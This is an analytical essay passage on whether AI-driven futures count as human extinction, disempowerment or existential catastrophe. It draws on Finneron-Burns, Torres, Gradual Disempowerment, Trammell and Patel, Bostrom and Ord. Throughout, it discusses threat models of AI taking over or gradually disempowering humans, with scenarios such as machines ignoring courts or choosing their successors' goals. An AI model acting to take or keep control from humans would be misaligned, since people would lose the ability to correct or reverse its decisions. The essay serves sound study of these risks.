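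In the first scenario, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Humans are not extinct by the biological rule, and on the total view this outcome would be somewhat better than extinction if the survivors were happy. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was. She doubts that anyone working to prevent extinction would be satisfied that a few happy people had survived, and she concludes that humanity is over.

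She admits the case is vague. If one or two people are too few to make up humanity, it is hard to say how many would be enough, just as it is hard to say how many grains of sand make a heap. She takes this as further evidence that counting bodies is the wrong approach.

Finneron-Burns discusses a thought experiment called the Stupid Virus, in which a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a variant, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. The survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, and there may be billions of them, but they no longer have complex language, art or science. Finneron-Burns argues that if humanity has ended in these cases, then humanity must have consisted partly of what humans can do.

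In Hell on Earth, everyone keeps their abilities but lives in misery, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny or after a climate disaster. She suspects most people would say humanity had not survived here either, because nobody is flourishing.

These cases suggest defining humanity by achievement, ability and flourishing rather than by species. Finneron-Burns's last case tests that idea. In it, everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or AI becomes conscious without any uploading. The machines have science, culture and emotions, and they may live longer and suffer less than we do. If humanity consists only of abilities and flourishing, it continues with no humans in it. Some philosophers accept this, including several who define humanity broadly enough to include machine descendants. Finneron-Burns rejects it, arguing that humanity means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it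 ends if any of these disappears.

She recognises that she must justify requiring bodies, since uploads could do everything that bodies let us do. She does so using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

Her definition explains why Last Man Standing and the Stupid Virus seem so much like extinction, but it has awkward results. If someone found a cure for the virus after ten years, humanity would have gone extinct and then returned, with most of the same people alive throughout. The result is even stranger in Hell on Earth. Billions of people who can reason, love their children and hope for rescue would belong to a humanity that no longer existed, though a rescuer would have good reason to think there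 was still someone to save. In both cases, it seems more natural to say that something terrible has happened to humanity than that it is extinct.

The appeal to kinship may not exclude uploads either. In F, the uploads remember their childhoods and still know their old friends. A person who felt closer to an uploaded sister than to a stranger with a body would not be obviously mistaken. Kinship excludes uploads, as Finneron-Burns wants, only if it depends on biology; if it depends on memory and affection, it supports counting them as human.

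By her definition, humanity survives in B. Its ten billion people have human bodies, can reason, have a culture and live well. They no longer matter to events, but her definition doesn't require them to. An opponent might point out that achievement is part of what she values, and that machines in B could make every important discovery. But her definition requires culture, and people can have one without being the best at anything. Chess players, for example, kept playing and improving after computers became unbeatable.

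B could still turn into the technological version of her Stupid Virus. If machines decide everything for a thousand years, people may stop learning things they never need to know. That loss of ability would end humanity at some point, though nobody would die of it and the human share would hardly change. People in B are described as living as well as in A, but that doesn't settle whether they lose this ability.

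C is harder to judge. Ten thousand people are far more than two, and they might have music, schools and happy lives. But Finneron-Burns discounts the survivors in Last Man Standing partly because they probably couldn't continue scientific or cultural progress. A town of ten thousand could continue some of it, though not much physics. Whether C counts as extinction under her definition therefore depends on how people live in the reserve, and perhaps on whether the machines let them study.

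She also compares humanity to a forest. The Great Sphinx of Giza can last without anyone building a second one, but trees die, so a forest lasts only if new trees grow. Humanity likewise needs new people, although nobody can say exactly how many. The comparison fits dilution well, because a wood of a thousand oaks is still a wood after farmers plant a million acres of wheat around it, and would stop being one only if it lost its oaks.

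### Uploads and augmented people

All these definitions need a rule about who is human, and machines make that rule much harder to write. Under Torres's minimal definition, humanity is extinct if examples of the type "humanity" existed at one time and none exist at some later time. Whether a future meets this definition therefore depends on what belongs to the type.

A biological definition fairly clearly excludes uploads, because an upload has no cells or genes and can't have children with a member of *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, if ten billion people upload and one couple refuses, the species survives until the couple and any descendants die. The case for including uploads is that a successful upload has the memories, skills, values and consciousness of the original, and might still consider itself human. Those who accept this argument would count the uploads in F as living humans,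 while those who think uploading only makes a copy would not.

Augmented people are easier to classify when the changes are small. Someone with an artificial heart is plainly human, and so is someone with a brain implant that restores hearing. If the implant also did calculus, the person would still be human under the biological rule, because their genes and ability to have children would be the same. Gradual replacement is harder to classify. If surgeons replaced a brain one cell at a time with working artificial parts, the patient would begin as a human and end up very like an upload, though no single operation would clearly have made the difference. Finneron-Burns's definition doesn't settle this case, because it requires human bodies but doesn't say how much of the body must be human.

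Torres takes a stricter view of augmentation. Torres's 2024 Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, describes merging brains with AI, the long-term aim of Musk's company Neuralink, as a step towards a world run by posthumans and therefore as a kind of "extinctionism", although Musk calls himself a humanist. The charge is weak as a claim about definitions, because people with implants would still be *Homo sapiens*. It is stronger as a prediction that the unaugmented, whom some transhumanists call "legacy humans", would end up marginalised or eliminated in such a world. Marginalisation would be a loss of power, and would be extinction only if the unaugmented later died out.

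*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) concentrates on human extinction rather than global catastrophes in general, partly because the survival of the species is a relatively concrete outcome that most people agree is important. Yet it leaves undecided whether emulations, another name for uploads, would count as human. For most of the paper's purposes this doesn't matter, since an AI that killed everybody and uploaded nobody would cause extinction on either view, but whether F is extinction depends on whether uploads count as human.

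Torres (2025) warns in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the ambiguity can hide a serious disagreement. Two people may both say they oppose human extinction, although one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would be glad to see a superior successor replace it. In May 2023 Altman, the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Torres argued that some notable signatories were not chiefly worried about the species. The statement doesn't define extinction, so it can't settle whether that is true. The EA Forum entry mentions only *Homo sapiens*, which is slight evidence against the idea that effective altruists always use the wider meaning.

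### What surveys and tournaments ask

The same ambiguity affects the probabilities reported in the news. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. Critch and Krueger report that the median researcher gave 5% to the worst outcome, "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example in that wording, so a researcher who expected people to survive under a permanent machine tyranny could properly have counted that outcome in the same category.

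AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped found, asked researchers a more specific question in 2022. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5%. Everyone could survive disempowerment, so the figure doesn't estimate the chance that everyone dies. It also doesn't show how much of the 5% each outcome accounts for. One researcher might have been thinking only of extinction and another only of C.

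In the same survey, AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to come about because humans were unable to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome as a whole. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap. Mentioning a loss of control may also have made the danger easier to imagine. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points between two such surveys means little if their wording differs.

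In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead defined human extinction as the world population falling below 5,000. Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated various risks and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

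This is a quasi-extinction threshold, like those conservation biologists use. A census could in principle show whether it had been crossed, and a population so small and probably scattered might not last long anyway. But neither B nor C, with its ten thousand people, counts as extinction under this definition, while a reserve of four thousand would. A forecaster who was certain that machines would take permanent control of ten billion healthy people should have answered 0%.

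Suppose that a forecaster gives A a 40% chance, B 30%, C 5%, D 5%, E 10% and F 10%. Her probability of extinction by the biological rule is the total for D, E and F, or 25%, and it falls to 15% if she thinks that uploads are human. The tournament's threshold gives the same figures, because C has too many people to meet it. Under AI Impacts' phrase, she might count everything except A and answer 60%. If she decided that the comfortable people in B were not severely disempowered and that uploads were human, she would answer 20%. Her reported probability therefore ranges from 15% to 60% depending on the wording and how she interprets it, even though her expectations about the world stay the same.

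Estimates of existential catastrophe are sometimes misreported as estimates of extinction. Torres writes that estimates of the probability of human extinction this century range from roughly 16% to 30%, and cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) as one of two sources. But Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 17%, is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people survive, so his figure for extinction alone would have to be lower.

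### Verdicts on the six futures

The table shows whether each definition is met, assuming that any disappearance is permanent and that AI caused the future in question, as the survey and the tournament's AI question require. "Functional" means unable to breed and recover without help.

| Definition | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last member has died | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
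| Functional | no | no | unclear | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
| Demographic | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
| Phyletic | no | no | no | no | no | arguable |
| Terminal | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
| Final | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Normative, if consciousness is essential | no | no | no | no | yes | no, if uploads are conscious |
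| Premature | no | no | no | depends on the goal | depends on the goal | depends on the goal |
| Finneron-Burns | no | no | depends on how people live | yes | yes | yes |
| Fewer than 5,000 people | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | no | probably | yes | yes | yes | depends on uploads and who decides |

A is not extinction under any of these definitions, even though humans there hold only a millionth of all intelligence. B qualifies only under AI Impacts' phrase, because that phrase also covers disempowerment. D and E are both extinctions in the plain sense, and also replacements. They differ only under normative extinction, which depends on whether the machines are conscious. F is the least settled because it depends largely on whether an upload is a person who has survived.

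None of the definitions mentions the human share of intelligence. Genetic swamping comes closest, but it concerns the share of ancestry within a population. The omission is reasonable because the human share, H / (H + M), stays above zero as long as H does, however large M becomes. The share reaches zero only when no human intelligence is left, and by then humans will usually already be extinct under the biological rule.

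A definition based on humans' share of intelligence would also have odd results. If humans counted as extinct below 1%, a company could make them extinct by switching on a data centre and reverse the extinction by switching it off, without any change in the number of living people. There may be good reasons to find a share of one in a million alarming, but they would have to concern power, value or proportion, because a species can be vastly outnumbered without being extinct.

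## Whether humans with a tiny share of intelligence keep any power

In human society, the more intelligent party often isn't in charge, contrary to what Musk assumes when he doubts that humans could control machines with a million times their intelligence. Heirs employ fund managers who understand finance far better than they do, and ministers without scientific training direct laboratories full of physicists. They can give orders because the law backs them and the police officers, judges and clerks who apply it are people with an interest in keeping it. A tiny share of intelligence therefore doesn't by itself deprive humans of power. The danger comes if machines also take over the work that upholds human authority and people can't take it back.

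*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. It rates human influence as a single number from 0 to 1, which can't show how people divide that influence among themselves.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how humans could lose power even if no machine plans a takeover or disobeys its owner. In most earlier accounts of an AI takeover, machines seize power suddenly. The paper's argument has six steps.

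1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions run on human labour and thought.
3. As machines replace that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, machines will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
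5. The institutions affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they can't even keep themselves alive.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers spend those wages. If machines do the same work for less, most people lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what firms make. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its competitors and may go bankrupt.

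Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, run the administration and use force. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Machine soldiers might obey such an order. A government that had such soldiers, ran its ministries on AI and taxed AI companies instead of wages could ignore a general strike, because the strike would not interrupt anything the government needed.

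States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a future AI-funded government with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and blames their reliance on oil for the "abject poverty" of most of their citizens. That description is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, although neither is a democracy. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, army and ministries. AI might be able to do those jobs, so the record of oil states probably understates the danger.

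Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas and habits that ruin their followers have tended to die out, because a society needed productive people to last. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, singles out this point for praise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt customs that leave its people idle, lonely or childless and still outcompete its neighbours. Machines could also write most of what people read and keep them company, so they would help form the opinions that guide how people vote.

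*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as where the decline begins, and claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Their political polarisation did not change measurably. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the later stages of the argument, because an algorithm that ranks posts is much simpler than a machine companion that talks to somebody every day for years.

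The fifth step is about why people might fail to stop this. Suppose voters who have lost their jobs demand a tax on AI companies. The companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and persuasion, and threaten to move abroad. If the tax fails, the companies will have a larger financial advantage over the voters in the next campaign.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their influence shrinks, as in B. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because machines use them more profitably.

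### Objections and later evidence

Davidson thinks these competitive pressures contribute to two more familiar dangers, AI pursuing its own goals and small groups using AI to seize power. Some critics go further and doubt that much danger would remain if AI reliably did what its users wanted. People could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing control and what to do about it. This would help, but the remedy might be to rebuild the country's system of government, and an AI designed to avoid political harm might refuse to help with that. Good advice also doesn't remove competition. A company director may know that replacing the last human managers is bad for humanity and still do it because her rivals have.

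Jan Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that readers often accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. This matters because most reassurances about one institution depend on another. People who expect the state to distribute machine profits need to explain why it would keep serving their interests. If their answer is that voters would insist, they also need to explain why machines would not come to shape what voters want.

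Another criticism, in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the argument's first step assumes institutions serve people well enough today for anyone to notice and correct a decline. If they don't, the warning signs might look like ordinary politics. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment*, the post that presented the argument on the forum LessWrong, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

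In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo imagines a world in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. Politicians rush to help industries that visibly collapse, but never find the slower loss of human influence urgent enough to deal with. The scenario is a plausible account of political attention, but it is hypothetical.

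*Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose researchers include two who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for exchanges likely to distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. The paper suggests that teams of people and AI will outcompete unaided people before AI works alone. If people in the winning teams mostly adopt the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still officially do it. A chatbot's bad influence on a few users is much less serious than the loss of a government, but the ratings show how people could prefer something that weakens their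 own judgement.

### Whether owners can stay in charge

If people lost their wages but owned the machines, they could live on the profits and still decide what the machines did. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a society somewhat like this in *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, enormous numbers of uploads, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. Because anyone can copy a good worker, competition drives an em's wages down to roughly the cost of running it. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages, but those with investments become very rich, since he expects the economy to double every month or so. An investment of $1,000 that grew at that rate would be worth about $17 billion after two years.

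Hanson expects the ems to leave human property mostly alone. The ems would rely on the same laws and courts to deal with one another, so robbing humans would put their own property at risk. Working people today rarely rob pensioners, even though they easily could. But a group can respect property among its own members and still take it from outsiders, as American settlers did when they enforced one another's land titles while seizing land from Native nations. Human property would be safer if it were legally hard to separate from machine property, for instance because humans and machines held shares in the same companies.

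In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek models both people and AI agents as entities that absorb resources, such as food or electricity, and supply services to the economy. He shows that machines could produce and use up large amounts of output without any human customers. Companies therefore wouldn't have to keep people prosperous in order to have someone to sell to. If humans and machines also compete for a resource in fixed supply, such as land, a growing machine population can push the price beyond what people can afford.

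*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Musk, concentrates on which humans would own the machines. It starts from the fact that tools and workers have so far needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so the share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40% in developed countries, would approach 100%.

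Few people own much of what would become valuable. In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore expect extreme inequality unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively, and they think such a tax would need international agreement because investors can move. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as in a high-tax one, but only a year if capital earns 100%. Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that these conclusions depend on several separate assumptions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

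Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive full automation. They write that power may come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that ordinary people might keep enough destructive power to demand a say. A commenter who writes as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to keep fewer people, or to lock them up. This seems right, and it makes the ability to do damage a poor basis for human power.

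The same commenter expects machines to end up owning most capital, and cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most wealth and controlled politics. They kept their land, but new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, made other people richer. Humans who own today's companies might likewise miss the investments that matter later, because AI investors would recognise them sooner.

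However, a comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that aristocrats never acted together to stop industry because they did not all want the same thing. Humans may be no more united. Many former aristocratic families also stayed rich, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses their decline as a model for a peaceful future in which humans and AI share power. The comparison is less comforting because the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed similar food, air and laws, and machines don't share most of those needs.

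### A worked example: 99% of the wealth

Suppose that humans own 99% of all wealth and machines own 1%. Both earn 30% a year. The machines reinvest everything, while humans consume about 5% of their wealth each year, so it grows by only 25%. After t years the human share of wealth is

99 × 1.25^t / (99 × 1.25^t + 1.30^t).

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start |
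|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 93% | about 70,000 |
| 100 | 66% | about 5 billion |
| 200 | 4% | about 24 billion billion |

Nobody steals anything, and humans save five sixths of their income and get richer every year. Machines still overtake them after about 117 years, with little to alarm anybody for most of the first century.

The result depends on the gap between the growth rates of human and machine wealth, which could easily be larger or smaller. If humans consumed only 1% of their wealth a year, machines would need almost 600 years to overtake them. If machines also invested better and earned 35%, they would need only 60 years. If machines spent 5% of their own wealth on things that earned nothing, the human share would stay at 99%.

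Law could also change the outcome. A yearly tax of about 3.8% on machine wealth would hold the shares steady if humans received and invested the proceeds. The example also assumes that machines can own property. If they can't, their share stays at zero, although a trust that owned a company run entirely by AI would come close to being a machine with property.

Because some people save much more than others, saving can preserve humanity's share of wealth while leaving most humans with little of it. Suppose that 1% of human wealth belongs to people or family trusts that reinvest everything, and the rest belongs to people who consume as before. After 200 years humans would still own about half of all wealth, but the reinvestors would hold 96% of the human share. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, which is that wealth will tend to end up with the patient, the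 already rich, and those who require their heirs to save.

Growth of 30% a year for two centuries is also hard to believe, because it would multiply machine wealth by about 6 × 10²². If returns fell to 2% and people kept consuming 5% of their wealth, human wealth would shrink. Scarce goods could be a problem even earlier. If humans and machines spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans could afford only about 4% of the land after 200 years, however many machine-made goods they could buy.

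Share of wealth is only a rough guide to power. Shareholders with 4% of a company seldom control it, but a government with little wealth of its own can regulate a rich company. The example shows how ownership could gradually shift away from humans under fair rules, but not who would make those rules.

### When voters can copy themselves

Elections could keep humans in charge of richer and cleverer machines, provided that the machines don't vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the difficulty that would arise if conscious machines had a good claim to vote. "One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can produce a million adult supporters before the next election. If the copies of one digital mind doubled in number every day, they would outnumber ten billion people in 34 days. Whoever could pay for the most copies would win, and could then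 rewrite property law and decide who received public money.

The same problem affects welfare payments. A government that pays $20,000 a year to each of ten billion people spends $200 trillion a year. If a trillion digital minds became eligible on equal terms, the same budget would give each recipient just under $200 a year, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves. We would probably change the constitution, for instance by making a person share one vote with all their copies. This rule would apply equally to humans and machines, and copying would bring no extra votes. It would be less fair to a copy that had lived its own life for 20 years and still held a billionth of a vote. A company could also evade the rule by making each new mind slightly different and registering it as a new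 person. A quota on new minds would prevent that, but only as long as the majority agreed to keep it.

Excluding machines altogether would be simpler, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating against minds with the same abilities and experiences as humans would resemble racial supremacy. They prefer a compromise in which humans securely keep a small share of vast resources, such as 0.01% of the total. They compare this with the protection societies give to costly minorities, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. To keep the arrangement stable, they suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, though they worry about engineering anyone's consent. Even if this worked, humans would be safe but not in control, because they would depend on the goodwill built into that majority and couldn't restore it if it faded.

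### Curious machines and protected chimpanzees

Musk offers another reason for hope. Since founding xAI in 2023, he has argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would want to keep humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without. No one yet knows whether anyone can make an AI reliably curious and keep it that way as it builds its successors.

Curiosity still wouldn't determine how many people an AI kept. A poll of ten thousand randomly chosen people can estimate the opinion of ten billion to within about one percentage point. For many purposes, a curious AI could learn nearly as much from the reserve in C as from the whole population in B. It might learn still more from experiments, and some of the most interesting things that happen to people, such as wars and famines, are terrible for them. It could also decide that recordings or simulations were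 enough, or find a more interesting use for the same matter. The argument works only if the AI cares how people fare, which curiosity alone doesn't ensure.

Musk's reply to Patel about the zones where humans protect chimpanzees has the same limits. The zones show that a more intelligent species can choose to protect another, but chimpanzees can't object when a government moves the boundary of a reserve. Conservationists estimate that only about 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, down from perhaps a million or more in 1900. People caused most of the loss because they wanted timber, farmland or meat, not because they were hostile to chimpanzees.

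The comparison with chimpanzees is too gloomy in one respect, because humans start with advantages over machines that chimpanzees never had over humans. People design the machines, write the laws and own the companies, and can use these advantages while they still have them. The comparison is too hopeful in another respect, because humans who protect chimpanzees often do so out of sympathy for a close relative. A machine shares no ancestry with us and would have that sympathy only if its training produced it.

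### Telling A from B

People live equally well in A and B, and a visitor might notice no difference. Both could have parliaments, and machines could give both the same excellent advice. The difference appears only when people want something the machines would not have chosen.

The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. A power that nobody has used for three centuries may no longer exist in practice, even if it remains in law. Human control over machines could fade in the same way, so the most useful sign of that control is whether people can reverse a major decision and sometimes do.

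Humans could keep power over the machines even if switching them off weren't easy. Most citizens of a democracy today can't simply vote to switch off a particular company's data centre, because courts and property rights prevent it, but they can elect a government that changes the law. People in B have no equivalent route, or have one that would do too much harm to use. If machines grow all the food and switching them off would starve a billion people, being able to do so gives humans very little power.

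Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the number of major corporate decisions AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a guide to whether humans can still understand it. These figures would give some warning, but a high AI share of decisions is compatible with A if people set the goals and can intervene. The following signs are more direct evidence of who is in charge.

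| Sign | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans reverse a major decision | They can, and have done so recently | They can't, or the cost would be ruinous |
| A human court rules against the machines | The machines comply | They comply only when it suits them |
| Humans ask why a machine did something | They can check the answer independently | They have to trust the machine's account |
| The machines need a new generation of software | Humans choose its goals | The machines choose |
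| People form political opinions | They have sources that the machines don't control | The machines supply nearly everything they read and hear |
| The machines stop for a week | Humans can keep essential services going | Essential services collapse |

A country could pass some of these tests and fail others, and a tiny group could pass all of them on behalf of everyone else. Testing also has to continue, because skills and institutions decay when nobody uses them. For example, a city would learn more about its independence by running its water supply without AI for one day a year than by reading a constitution.

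A is therefore possible in principle at a ratio of a million to one, but besides obedient machines, humans would need to keep the means of enforcing their decisions, and probably a broad share of ownership. B is disempowerment if the arrangement is permanent. If its people could take control back but prefer not to, they have delegated power rather than lost it. Whether a permanent B is also an existential catastrophe depends on what kind of future they and the machines would have. The people in C are disempowered on any reading, since machines decide even what happens inside the reserve. Disempowerment doesn't apply to D and E, because nobody survives.

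How much power uploaded humans would keep depends on who controls the hardware. Uploads who owned and maintained their own computers could hold as much power as people do now, and could run faster or copy themselves to keep up with other machines. Uploads who lived on somebody else's computers would be weaker than any human minority in history, because the owner could pause, copy or delete them.

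## Whether such a future is an existential catastrophe

Human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. Most philosophers who study existential risk judge a catastrophe by how much value the long-term future loses, rather than by whether our species survives. So D, in which conscious machines live good lives after humans have gone, may not be an existential catastrophe, while B, in which ten billion people live comfortably under machine rule, may be one.

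### Bostrom's four classes

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) graded risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. On his scale, a car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He defined existential risks as those in which a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the prisoner, so a terminal outcome need not be fatal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

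He divided existential disasters into four classes.

- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity, meaning beings with far greater abilities than ours.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
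- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or achieves only a minuscule part of them.

In Bostrom's classification, a machine takeover can be a bang or a shriek. A bang involves the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a shriek, the same kind of badly programmed machine creates a world that counts as a narrow form of posthumanity. The boundary is unclear because the giant calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so the example fits the definition of a bang only if such a machine isn't intelligent life. The takeover is an existential disaster in either case.

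People can cause a shriek without losing control of any machine. Bostrom imagined a small group controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. He also imagined an upload making itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and stopping others from doing the same. Even A could become a shriek if the people in charge permanently committed the machines to a narrow set of goals.

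A slow loss of values is what Bostrom called a whimper, and the most likely cause he gave is evolution. Suppose self-copying beings race to colonise space. Those that use all their resources to send out more probes will spread faster than those that use some for music or friendship, and eventually almost nobody may be left who cares about either, even if nobody attacks anybody. Bostrom thought such a race might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so people could determine the outcome long before the loss became visible.

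Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions slowly stop serving people, is as gradual as what Bostrom calls a whimper. It counts as a whimper if the machines are a posthuman civilisation and drift away from everything we value. If only the development of humans counts, B and C are crunches. B's high standard of living doesn't rule this out, since Bostrom's example of a crunch is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which most citizens are comfortable.

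D might not belong to any of the four classes. It isn't a bang, because intelligent life continues, and if the machines achieve a wide range of what is desirable, it isn't a shriek or a whimper either. But Bostrom noted that many people now alive would like to reach the posthuman future themselves. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a shriek, because nearly everyone alive today would die first. Bostrom left open whether a desirable future has to include them, but if it does, a version of D in which the machines killed them would clearly be an existential disaster.

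### Whose potential counts

Bostrom's encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* (2003) lists a change of species among the threats to human survival. Genetic engineering might turn people into what is arguably a different species, or they might upload their minds into computers, where evolution could run much faster. He adds in brackets that whether extinction in this sense would be bad "presumably depends on what humans become instead".

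This applies most directly to F. It supports D less strongly, because in D humans need not have become the machines. In the same list, Bostrom has a separate entry for AI takeover, in which a badly programmed AI destroys humanity, and he makes no such remark there.

Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* (2013) makes the definition more exact. Extinction must be "premature", so it doesn't count if intelligent life lasts as long as physics allows. The potential at stake is for "desirable future development", so machines that filled the galaxy with something worthless would not preserve it. Bostrom kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he saw no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. He wrote that it need not be a catastrophe in any sense if people altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people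 like us.

The phrase awkwardly implies that Earth-originating intelligent life would have recovered if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth millions of years later. Bostrom had already conceded in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents we create, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. He concentrates on humans because they are the only moral agents we know of. If humans failed, he writes, the world would lose the capacity to work out what is best and do it. Humanity's potential, as he means it, includes what moral agents could do for animals and the environment as well as for themselves.

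On this definition, the machines in D can inherit humanity's potential. Finneron-Burns would reject this conclusion because she thinks humanity requires human bodies. E is harder to judge. A machine might weigh moral arguments and act on the best of them without experiencing anything, and philosophers disagree about whether such a machine would be a moral agent. If it would be, humanity in Ord's sense survives in E, and E would be a catastrophe only if the machines were never going to create beings who could enjoy the universe. They might create such beings if they concluded that a universe without experience is a waste.

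### Good extinction and bad extinction

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) argued that the two usual definitions both fail. One is Bostrom's. The other, which Torres thought more common in practice, equates existential risk with a threat to the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

The definition by species faces the problem of good extinction. Torres imagines that over millions of years, natural selection turns humans into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*. Its members are wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are, and they learn to keep dangerous technologies from ever being used. The definition by species counts this as an existential catastrophe because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, even though the change looks like an improvement.

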